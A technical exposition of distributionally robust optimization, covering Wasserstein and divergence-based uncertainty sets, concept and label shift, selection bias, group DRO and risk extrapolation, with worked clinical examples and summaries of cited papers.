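$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(z') - \ell(z)\big] \le L\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')\big].$$

This holds for every plan, so one can use the cheapest. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction, and therefore

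$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big| \le L \cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

If a model's loss changes by at most 0.2 per standard deviation of blood pressure, the recalibration can raise its expected loss by at most 0.1. The same limit applies to the fault and to any other shift within a ball of radius 0.5.

The bound suggests one way to become robust, which is to make the model less sensitive to its inputs. For linear regression with squared loss, Hanselle and colleagues show that training over a small Wasserstein ball does roughly this. When only the inputs can move, the robust objective is approximately

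$$\text{ordinary loss} + 2r\,\|\beta\|_{*} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - \hat{y}_i|,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $\|\beta\|_{*}$ measures the size of the model's coefficients. So the method is close to ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients. It doesn't need to know which way the readings will move.

The bound does not usefully limit error rates, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision threshold and so has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when the reading on the original monitor is above 0, and the model applies that rule, so it makes no errors on the source data. If every reading within 0.16 standard deviations of the threshold moves just across it, the error rate rises to about 12.6%, even though readings move by only 0.01 standard deviations on average. Most classifiers train on a smoother loss,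 for which the bound can still hold.

### Searching for damaging changes

The worst-case problem ranges over every distribution in the ball, but it breaks down into a separate search for each case. For a continuous loss and a continuous transport cost, Sinha and colleagues use the identity

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma r + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(z)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z) = \sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma\,c(z',z)\big\}.$$

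Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. For each case $z$, the adversary looks for an altered version $z'$ whose loss is high even after subtracting the penalty for moving from $z$ to $z'$.

Half of the identity follows from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, which gives $\ell(z') \le \phi_\gamma(z) + \gamma\,c(z',z)$ for any pair of cases. Averaging over a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ whose average $c(z',z)$ is at most $r$ shows that the expected loss under $Q$ is at most $\gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]$ for every penalty $\gamma$. It is harder to prove that this bound is tight for the best $\gamma$.

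The threshold example illustrates the search, even though its loss is not continuous. The adversary adds one error by moving a patient across the threshold, which is worthwhile if the distance is less than $1/\gamma$. With a radius of 0.5, the penalty $\gamma$ that uses up the whole budget is about 0.71. The adversary then moves everyone within 1.40 standard deviations of the threshold, and the error rate is 84%.

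Sinha and colleagues choose the penalty and let it determine the radius. Their algorithm draws a training case, alters it in small steps to raise the penalized loss, and updates the model on the result. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the penalized loss has a single maximum, so the steps lead to it. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. A high penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the guarantee doesn't hold for large radii, where the method is only a heuristic. For networks with ReLU units, a common component with a kink in its response, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard, so they recommend smoother units.

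They also derive a certificate, an upper limit on the worst-case loss for distributions near the source. One can compute it from the training data by adding $\gamma r$, the training average of $\phi_\gamma$, and an allowance for sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. They concede that the allowance may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate against test results.

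On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all the methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. When the test images were altered to cause errors, every method that trained on altered images beat ERM. Their method was the most robust at the levels meant to represent imperceptible changes but did worse than the other methods when the changes were large, as one would expect from a guarantee that applies at small radii.

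### When every case may move a fixed distance

Adversarial training, a standard defence against small malicious changes to inputs, allows each input to move by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|u\| \le \varepsilon}\ell(\theta; x+u, y)\Big].$$

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves that for any model this expected loss equals the worst-case expected loss over a type-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball with the labels held fixed. The ball contains exactly the distributions produced by transport plans that move no case more than $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a similar equivalence using a single distance that is infinite whenever probability moves from one label to another.

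Adversarial training is therefore DRO with a particular distance, and it protects against a different set of shifts than DRO with a type-1 ball does. The table shows the distances for three shifts in the threshold example, with labels fixed.

| Shift | Type-1 | Type-2 | Type-$\infty$ | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| The highest 10% of readings rise by 5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 5 | 0% |
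| Everyone within 1.40 of the threshold moves just across it | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 84% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adversarial training covers the recalibration, as well as any combination of separate errors of up to 0.5 for each patient. It does not cover the fault, and still wouldn't if the fault affected only the highest 0.1% of readings. (In this example the fault is harmless, since the patients it affects are ill and the model already labels them as ill.)

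Pydi and Jog also show that an adversary with a type-$p$ budget can do at least as much damage as one who moves each point by up to the same amount. In the example, the worst-case error at a radius of 0.5 is 38% for type $\infty$, 73% for type 2 and 84% for type 1. The actual recalibration causes an error of 19%. The worst-case error is twice that even for type $\infty$, the smallest of these sets, because the adversary can move healthy patients up and ill patients down, whereas a recalibration moves everyone in the same direction.

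### Which changes count as small

All these results depend on how distance is defined. When each patient has several measurements, one shift may be much more likely than another of the same distance. A clinic's scales are unlikely to drift far, but patients' reports of how much they drink could change a lot when the questionnaire changes.

Sun and colleagues let the cost differ across features. They ask how likely feature $j$ is to stay within a distance $u_j$ of its original value after the shift, call that probability $\rho_j$, and set the cost per unit of movement to

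$$\gamma_j = \frac{-\ln(1-\rho_j)}{u_j}.$$

If an expert is 90% sure that body weight will move by at most 0.5 standard deviations, the penalty per unit of movement is 4.6. For reported drinking, which the expert is 90% sure will move by at most 2 standard deviations, the penalty is 1.15.

For logistic regression with numerical features and fixed labels, their formulation then reduces to

$$\min_\beta\ \text{average loss} + r \cdot \max_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{\gamma_j}.$$

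The same coefficient therefore adds four times as much to the penalty term for drinking as for weight, so training favours models that rely less on the drinking answer, which may change. In the most favourable comparison, the method lowered average calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by 36% relative to the previous best method. Sun and colleagues also report that it still performed well when the estimates of $\rho_j$ were imprecise. But it does require a rough idea of which features will change.

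Images are harder because individual pixels mean so little. If a new camera makes every pixel 0.1 brighter in a greyscale scan of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$. If a tumour shows up as a white patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background and someone paints it out, the distance is also $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10$.

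A ball large enough to include the new camera's scans will then also contain scans in which the tumour has gone but the label is still "tumour". No model can classify both these and ordinary healthy scans correctly. Reducing the radius enough to exclude the impossible cases also excludes the new camera's scans. The problem is worse when the background of a photograph is replaced. If half the pixels change by 0.5, the distance is about 35, even though the object is unchanged.

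One response is to measure distance between learned features. An encoder $g$, usually part of a neural network, turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, and the cost becomes $\|g(x) - g(x')\|$. With a suitable encoder, the new camera would count as a small change and the missing tumour as a large one.

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) uses a version of this idea to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that should work in varied environments. An encoder maps each environment to a point in a latent space. The adversary moves these points within a Wasserstein ball, and a decoder turns the moved points into new environments for training. The latent variables are also trained to predict how poorly the policy performs in each environment, so that distances in the latent space reflect differences that affect performance.

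The Wasserstein distance only averages distances in the latent space, so any correspondence between those distances and physical differences has to come from the encoder. The paper is therefore wrong to claim that the Wasserstein distance ensures this correspondence. The paper does report that moving points in the latent space produced meaningful variations in practice, which is some evidence that its encoder provided the correspondence.

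An encoder that works well on the source data may not work well on the target. If all its training scans came from one camera, training didn't require it to give similar features to scans from another, so the new scans may be as far from the old ones in features as they were in pixels. The encoder may also discard information that the final model uses. If it ignores background colour, the decoder can't vary that colour independently of the features the encoder keeps. A classifier that relies on background colour then gets no protection against changes in it, however large the radius.

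## Changes in how labels depend on inputs

A new strain of a disease may make a diagnosis more likely for patients with the same symptoms, even though the distribution of patients' records stays the same. Some ambiguity sets exclude all concept shifts of this kind. Others include many of them, because reweighting inputs and labels jointly can change the probability of each label for a given input, as long as both labels occur for that input.

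### Reweighting the labels

Consider patients with one particular blood-pressure reading, and suppose that 20% of them are ill in the source and 80% in the target. At this reading, ill patients become 4 times as common and healthy ones a quarter as common. If every patient had this reading, the divergences would be

$$\chi^2 = 0.2\,(4-1)^2 + 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{4}-1\right)^2 = 2.25, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = 0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.83.$$

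If only some patients have the reading and nothing else changes, both divergences are proportional to the share who do, while the largest ratio remains 4. The bounded-ratio set that was just large enough for the clinic's move from 10% to 40% rural patients therefore contains this change too, even if every patient has the reading. The chi-square ball sized for the same move contains it if up to 44% of patients have the reading, and the Kullback-Leibler ball if up to 37% do.

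The required size grows quickly as the label becomes more certain in the source:

| Chance of disease, source to target | Largest ratio | Chi-square | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 4 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| 5% to 95% | 19 | 17.1 | 2.65 |
| 1% to 99% | 99 | 97.0 | 4.50 |
| 0% to 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last row is the case where doctors lower the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes. Patients with readings between the new and old thresholds were all healthy by definition and are now all diabetic. No reweighting of the training data can reproduce this change, because the data contains no diabetic patients with those readings.

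This concept shift lies outside every reweighting set, but a total variation ball can contain it if the ball's definition allows for new cases. If 3% of patients have readings between the two thresholds, a radius of 0.03 is enough, and the worst-case error is at most 3 percentage points above the source error. The harm is also limited under ordinary training (ERM). By a bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), ERM's target error exceeds the lowest achievable by at most twice the average change in the labelling rule, or 6 points in this case, plus terms for sampling error and changes in the inputs.

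An uncertainty set that varies only the input distribution contains no concept shift, however large its radius, because every distribution in it has the form $Q_X(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the same as in the source distribution. Marginal DRO uses such a set.

### Why no set can usefully cover every relation

An ambiguity set could contain every possible relation between inputs and labels, but training on it would be pointless. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have the same inputs and opposite labels, so that every patient who is ill under one is healthy under the other. Whatever a classifier $h$ predicts for a patient, it is wrong under exactly one of the two. Averaging over patients gives

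$$\mathrm{err}_{Q_1}(h) + \mathrm{err}_{Q_2}(h) = 1,$$

so the larger error is at least one half. A coin flip has an expected error of exactly one half under every distribution, which makes it minimax: no classifier has a lower worst-case error. The argument doesn't mention the training data, so collecting more of them doesn't help. With $k$ labels, a similar argument puts the worst-case error at $1 - 1/k$ or higher.

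This can happen even if the set contains no complete reversals. At a reading where 20% of patients are ill, the best prediction is "healthy". If the set allows the chance of disease at that reading to reach 50%, no rule can guarantee an error below 50% for those patients, because either prediction would be wrong half the time. Raising the chance from 20% to 50% requires a ratio of only 2.5.

A designer might hope to learn which relation holds from the target itself. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has labelled cases from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. Unlabelled cases can't distinguish $Q_1$ from $Q_2$, since the inputs are identical. The paper examines three assumptions that might make learning possible:

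- The source and target have similar distributions of inputs.
- Some classifier among those available has a low error on both source and target.
- The label's dependence on the input is the same in both (the covariate shift assumption).

The first two are enough together, by a bound that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error on source and target, and call that combined error $\lambda$. Where $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. The rate of disagreement on the target is at most the rate on the source plus $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions give to any region where two available classifiers disagree. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

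$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(h) + d + \lambda.$$

If the target has the source's inputs with every label reversed, $d$ is 0 but $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound is useless.

Ben David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of the first two assumptions is not enough. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability even when covariate shift holds and the input distributions are close as measured by $d$.

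Covariate shift rules out a change in the relation between inputs and labels, but that guarantees little if the source and target don't share inputs. Suppose readings range evenly from 0 to 100, and the source monitor reports only even numbers and the target monitor only odd ones. Patients with even readings are ill above 50, and patients with odd readings are ill below 50. This rule is the same in the source and target, so covariate shift holds. Models that classify patients by a single threshold can barely separate the two sets of readings, so $d$ is small. But the threshold model that fits the source perfectly is wrong about every target patient.

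The same paper shows that reweighting the source to match the target's inputs is also unreliable. It describes pairs of tasks whose available inputs look the same, but where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other. Learning features that have the same distribution in source and target can also fail. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the source error is small, yet the model fails on the target.

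These negative results apply to any method that has no labelled examples from the target distribution, including DRO. A useful guarantee against concept shift therefore needs an assumption about how the relation between inputs and labels can change.

### Changing the label frequencies together

One possible assumption is label shift, which Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use as one of two ways to give a shift more structure. The frequency of each label changes, while the distribution of inputs that goes with each label stays the same. For example, a disease may spread from 10% to 40% of patients without changing its symptoms. The odds of disease at every reading then increase by the same factor,

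$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.1/0.9} = 6.$$

At a reading where 20% of patients were ill, 60% now are.

Group DRO covers every label shift if its two training groups are the ill and the healthy. A model that is wrong about 10% of each group has an error of 10% at any disease rate. The chance of disease at a single reading can still rise from 20% to nearly 100%, but the coin-flip result doesn't apply because the adversary can't raise that chance at one reading and lower it at another. The guarantee doesn't cover a new strain with different symptoms.

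### Worst-case conditional subpopulations

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the designer choose which part of the data may change. Variables $Z$ keep their distribution, variables $W$ may change given $Z$, and the remaining variables $V$ depend on both as before. The source factors into

$$P(Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(V \mid W,Z),$$

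and the adversary replaces only the middle part. It picks the subpopulation with the highest loss, using only $Z$ and $W$, and must keep the same share $\alpha$ of patients at every value of $Z$. This is the bounded-ratio set applied at each $Z$ separately, with $Q(w \mid z)/P(w \mid z)$ at most $1/\alpha$. If $Z$ is the input and $W$ the label, the set allows concept shift directly.

In the paper's main example, a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, uses whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test as one of its inputs. Demographics and disease status are fixed, but ordering habits may change. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill and that doctors test half of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so that 36% of tested patients are ill. If another hospital has the same share of ill patients but tests 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, only 18% of its tested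 patients are ill, so a test order is weaker evidence of illness there. The largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of a testing decision is 4, because healthy patients are tested 40% of the time instead of 10%, so the set contains this hospital at $\alpha = 0.25$.

Data on ordering habits at other hospitals could help set $\alpha$. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a model at one hospital, where 11% of patients had the test, and evaluated it at a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients but tested 23% of them. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case subpopulation also had a testing rate of 23% when $\alpha$ was 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to its estimated worst-case accuracy at that $\alpha$, and well within the 95% confidence interval.

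This is encouraging, since the worst case was not much worse than what happened. But the result comes from one pair of hospitals, and the comparison used the second hospital's testing rate to choose $\alpha$. An overall rate of 23% also doesn't show that the ratio stayed within $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$ for every kind of patient.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that a plausible value of $\alpha$ is often hard to find. In their laboratory testing example, the worst case at $\alpha = 0.2$ is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones. The uncertainty set includes such a hospital whenever doctors at the source test at least 20% of healthy patients and leave at least 20% of ill patients untested.

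One proposal is to limit how much the log-odds of a patient being tested can change. If doctors test 20% of healthy patients and 80% of ill ones, a limit of 1 for each group lets these rates move as far as about 40% and 60%, but not to 100% and 0%. Testing rates for ill and healthy patients at several hospitals would give some evidence for how large the limit should be. The designer still has to decide which pattern of change is realistic, such as one adjustment for all healthy patients or a different one for each age.

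### Selection on unobserved factors

Sometimes the source differs from the target because of who ends up in the data. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, consider people who answer an online health survey. Suppose that each person in the target either enters the data ($S=1$) or doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the relation in the source is

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid x,y)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid x)}.$$

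If people with depression are less likely to answer than others of the same age, sex and income, the survey understates their share. Sahoo and colleagues assume that the fraction on the right lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ for some number $\Gamma \ge 1$, which is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)} \le \Gamma.$$

The distribution of inputs may change almost freely within the source's support. At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no concept shift. A label's probability can change from 20% to 80% only if $\Gamma$ is at least 4, and a label that was certain in the source stays certain at every $\Gamma$. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) applies the same limit to clinical trials whose volunteers differ from the patients who will later receive the treatment.

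For outcomes on a continuous scale, the adversary multiplies the probability of the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of outcomes at each input by $\Gamma$ and divides the probability of the rest by $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma = 4$, it quadruples the weight of the worst fifth. The training method learns two functions, one that predicts the outcome and one that estimates the loss above which an outcome counts among the worst. If the model is flexible enough to solve the problem separately at each input, the best model is the same whatever the target's mix of inputs. A linear model has to trade off errors at different inputs, so choosing the best one also requires knowing that mix.

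Sahoo and colleagues use a small example to compare this set with a joint one, which applies the same limits to the ratio for each combination of input and label. Three quarters of cases have input 1 and a label of 10 or $-10$, and the rest have input 0 and a label of 4 or $-4$. The positive label has probability two thirds at both inputs. Under squared loss, ERM predicts 3.33 for input 1 and 1.33 for input 0.

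With separate limits at each input, both predictions shrink as $\Gamma$ grows and reach zero at $\Gamma = 1.5$, when the set first allows positive and negative outcomes to be equally likely. This is the regression counterpart of the coin flip. With the joint set, the prediction for input 1 falls to 1.0 at $\Gamma = 1.5$, while the prediction for input 0 stays at 1.33 for every $\Gamma$. The adversary can raise the loss more by exploiting the larger errors at input 1, so it never changes the relation at input 0. So even if a joint set contains a concept shift, training on it may give little protection where that shift occurs.

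The response rate gives some evidence about $\Gamma$. Suppose that 44% of people with a certain record answer a survey and that 20% of those who answer are ill. If none of the people who didn't answer are ill, the true share is 8.8%, and if all of them are, it is 64.8%. A $\Gamma$ of 3.24 covers this range. With a response rate of 5%, the range is 1% to 96%, and covering it requires $\Gamma = 20$. These ranges hold regardless of why people don't answer. But both include 50%, so no prediction for that record can guarantee an error below one half. A narrower range requires outside information, such as a second survey that reaches more people.

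Sahoo and colleagues trained models to predict anxiety and depression scores from an online survey with over 1.1 million responses and a response rate of 2–10%, then tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. As $\Gamma$ increased, the loss on the telephone survey first fell and then rose, while the loss on the online survey rose. The conditional set performed better than the joint set at each value of $\Gamma$ they tried.

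A designer without the telephone survey's outcomes wouldn't know which value of $\Gamma$ gave the lowest loss on that survey. The survey also asked different questions, so Sahoo and colleagues used a conversion formula to estimate its scores from a different measure. Part of the apparent concept shift may therefore come from measurement rather than from who answered.

### Separate limits for inputs and concepts

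Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, try to cover both kinds of change when the training data come from several domains. For each training domain $S$, their set consists of the distributions $H$ that satisfy

$$C_{\text{cov}}(S,H) \le \rho_1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{conc}}(S,H) \le \rho_2.$$

The first cost is a transport cost between learned features, and is infinite if the label changes. The second is the average loss on $H$ of an auxiliary model trained on another domain. Keeping this loss low steers the adversary towards cases that the auxiliary model gets right and the current model gets wrong. The two domains may follow different labelling rules in these cases.

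As written, however, the second limit can't add any concept shift to the set. A distribution must satisfy both limits, so the set is only part of the transport ball, where the relation between inputs and labels can change only as it did when the clinic recalibrated its monitor. The second cost depends only on $H$, so it doesn't measure a distance from $S$. If the other domain's model does badly on $S$, a small $\rho_2$ excludes $S$ itself.

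Duan and colleagues give each cost a penalty weight, chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it. These tests are evidence of how well the weights will work in the target if the relation between inputs and labels varies among the training domains in about the way it will vary in the target.

In their own example, an online retailer trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again, using customers who joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer. Customers who received large discounts by email had been more likely to leave, but after the offer began they were less likely to. A neural network's probability of ranking a customer who leaves above one who stays fell from 0.729 to 0.676. All the training customers joined before the offer, so splitting them by month would not have produced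 a domain of customers who joined after it.

### Variables missing from the records

Some concept shifts occur only because the records leave something out. If $g$ is an unrecorded variable, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,g).$$

The left side changes whenever the mix of $g$ among people with the same record changes, even if $P(y \mid x,g)$ stays the same. For example, among the patients whose records omitted where they lived, a larger rural share raised the disease rate for the same symptoms from 13% to 25%.

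In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) list unrecorded factors as one cause of concept shift, alongside changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour. As one remedy, they suggest looking for additional inputs that make the relation between inputs and labels stable again.

If the clinic records where patients live, the same shift becomes a change in the distribution of inputs. The rural share rises from 10% to 50%, so a set that reweights only inputs, which excluded the shift before, now contains it if the set allows ratios of up to 5. A model can then predict a 10% chance of disease for urban patients and 40% for rural patients, and both predictions stay correct in any mix. Group DRO needs residence recorded only in the training data.

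Recording the variable moves the change into the inputs, where the designer can measure it or allow for it without also allowing arbitrary changes to the labels. It does not make the shift smaller. Among patients with these symptoms, the chi-square divergence between source and target is 0.13 if the records omit residence and 1.78 if they include it.

Even if the clinic can't record residence, knowing its effect can help set $\Gamma$. No mix of urban and rural patients can raise the disease rate for these symptoms above 40%, so the rate is never more than about 3.1 times the source rate of 13%. A small study that recorded residence could supply those numbers.

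All of this requires that the relation between inputs and labels is stable once the missing variable is known, and that the source contains the relevant values of that variable. The change in the diabetes threshold meets the first condition if the clinic records which guideline the doctor used, because the diagnosis then follows from the reading and the guideline. But every source patient was diagnosed under the old guideline, so reweighting the source still can't produce the target.

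## New domains and groups absent from training

Group DRO's guarantee covers every mixture of its training groups, but the data distribution at a hospital that contributed no training data is rarely such a mixture. To cover that hospital, the ambiguity set has to include distributions that are not mixtures of the training groups, and someone has to choose which kinds of shift to allow and how large they can be.

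### Mixtures of training domains

Suppose a model trains on data from two clinics. At the first, 20% of patients are over 65 and 10% smoke. At the second, 40% are over 65 and 30% smoke. If we plot each clinic as a point, with one axis for age and one for smoking, every mixture of the two lies on the line between them. A mixture in which 30% of patients are over 65 therefore has 20% smokers. A new clinic where 30% are over 65 and 30% smoke is not a mixture, even though both figures are within the range seen in training.

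The mixtures of two training clinics' distributions form a line segment. A third clinic off that line turns the segment into a triangle, and in general the mixtures of $m$ clinics form a shape with at most $m-1$ dimensions. The space of possible distributions has far more, about one for each combination of record and label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) points out that group DRO's set has at most one direction of variation per domain, however complex the data. If ten clinics supply records with hundreds of entries, an eleventh clinic's distribution will almost certainly lie outside their mixtures.

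A model's loss at a new hospital can still be no higher than its loss on the worst training domain, even if the hospital isn't a mixture of the training domains. Its patients might be easy to diagnose, for example. But the training data can't confirm that this bound holds, and it may hold for one model and not another. If losses could follow any pattern across cases, the bound would be guaranteed only for mixtures, because for any other domain some pattern would give a higher average loss there than in every training domain.

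Averaging over many domains doesn't remove this limit. For losses between 0 and 1, *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) bounds how much a model's average loss can rise when the mix of domains changes from $\Pi$ to $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}[L] \le \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}[L] + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,\Pi)}.$$

When the clinic goes from 10% to 40% rural patients, the bound on the existing model's error is about 47%, while the actual error is 15%. If $G$ includes a domain with no weight in $\Pi$, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

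### New groups and new kinds of case

A group can be new to the model without containing any new kind of patient. An uncertainty set that allows enough reweighting of individual patients would cover a new branch of the clinic beside a retirement village, if the people there are just like the older patients the clinic already treats.

The uncertainty set has to include distributions with cases absent from the training data if it is to cover children at a clinic that has treated only adults. Covering patients infected with a new strain of a disease requires distributions in which the relation between inputs and labels differs from the one in training.

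Real groups can differ from the training data both in their inputs and in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Duan and colleagues studied an online retailer whose discounts had never exceeded 20% before a "buy one, get two free" offer. The later customers therefore had inputs outside the training range, and the relation between discounts and departures had also changed. On a two-dimensional map of customers' features, the earlier and later customers barely overlapped, though such maps can exaggerate gaps. An uncertainty set that allowed new inputs but kept the old relation would have accounted for only the first of these changes.

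### Extrapolating from the training domains

Krueger and colleagues assume that new domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from one another, but perhaps by more. Their method, risk extrapolation, lets the adversary use negative mixture weights down to a minimum $\lambda_{\min}$. If $L_e$ is the expected loss on domain $e$, then the worst case is

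$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e L_e \;=\; (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e L_e + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m L_e.$$

At $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ this is group DRO. For the clinic's existing model, with errors of 5% on urban patients and 30% on rural ones, a minimum weight of $-0.5$ raises the worst case from 30% to

$$1.5 \times 30\% - 0.5 \times 5\% = 42.5\%.$$

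The alternative model, with errors of 8% and 15%, has a worst case of 18.5%. If its urban error rose from 8% to 10% and nothing else changed, the worst case would fall to 17.5%. So a model can lower its worst case under this objective by doing worse on its best domain. Krueger and colleagues accept this drawback because a model with equal losses in all training domains keeps the same loss when a shift magnifies the differences between those domains.

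The 42.5% is not necessarily the error rate at any possible clinic. The weights add up to 1, but the combination may give some cases a negative probability. It describes a real distribution only if

$$1.5\,P_{\text{rural}}(z) \ge 0.5\,P_{\text{urban}}(z) \quad \text{for every case } z,$$

so no kind of case can be more than three times as common among urban patients as among rural ones. If 20% of urban patients and 40% of rural patients smoke, the combination has 50% smokers, which is plausible. If 10% of urban patients and 2% of rural ones cycle to work, it has $-2\%$ cyclists. And if the records say where patients live, the combination is 150% rural and $-50\%$ urban, which is impossible.

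For a minimum weight of $-a$, the permitted ratio is $(1+a)/a$. It falls from 3 at $a = 0.5$ to 1.1 at $a = 10$, so stronger extrapolation requires training domains that are more alike. The guarantee still holds for the real distributions in the set, but impossible combinations make it looser. For example, with a minimum weight of $-3$, the existing model's "worst-case error" is 105%.

Even when the combination is a valid distribution, a new domain may not resemble it. It does in the Colored MNIST experiment, where a model has to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and each digit is red or green. In one training domain 80% of green digits are high, in the other 90%, and in the test domain 10%. A model that relies on colour is wrong on 20% and 10% of digits in the two training domains and on 90% in the test domain. The best model that relies on shape is wrong on 25% in every domain.

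Group DRO should pick colour, since its worst training error is 20%. But the test domain is 8 times the first training domain minus 7 times the second: $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$. With a minimum weight of $-7$, the colour model's worst-case error is $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, and the shape model's is much lower. The shape model has the lower worst-case error at any minimum weight below $-0.5$.

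Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 66.1% for risk extrapolation, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. A variant that penalizes the variance of the domain losses reached 68.7%. They acknowledge that some results in this comparison involved tuning on the test set. On four benchmark datasets where they tuned only on the training domains, the variant's accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's.

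They also prove that equal losses can identify causes. Suppose the data follow a linear model and the training domains include three different interventions on each input, where an intervention fixes the input at a chosen value. Any linear model with the same mean squared error in all of these domains must use the true causal coefficients. The proof assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the label, that the domains differ only through interventions on inputs, and that label noise is the same at all input values. With 100 inputs, this takes 300 interventions. If one domain is noisier than another, equalizing the losses may require making good predictions worse.

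### Interpolation and extrapolation over many rounds

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, ask how much harder it is to extrapolate from training domains than to interpolate between them. They define interpolation as mixing the domains with non-negative weights, and extrapolation as allowing weights as low as $-\alpha$. We can't learn much about the difference from a single worst case, because in both settings the adversary picks one of finitely many corners of the set of allowed weights.

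They therefore study a repeated game. In each round the learner picks a model $\theta_t$, the adversary picks a combination of a fixed list of domains, and the learner then sees the resulting loss function $f_t$. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta),$$

its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average gap per round goes to zero.

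The theorems assume that each domain's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. For interpolation, let the curvature lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, and let $g$ be a slope that the adversary can always force, whichever model the learner picks. (If one model were best in every domain, $g$ would be zero.) Every learner's worst-case regret is then at least

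$$\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T.$$

ERM on all the domains met so far also has regret of order $\log T$, so no method has a better rate.

Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex loss from another can give a loss that isn't convex. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the following:

- If the adversary can react to each model, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$.
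- If the adversary must fix its whole sequence in advance, achieving such slow growth is NP-hard.
- Even with unlimited computing power, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. A version of ERM with random noise achieves this rate if it has a solver for the non-convex problems.

Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds $\log T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100.

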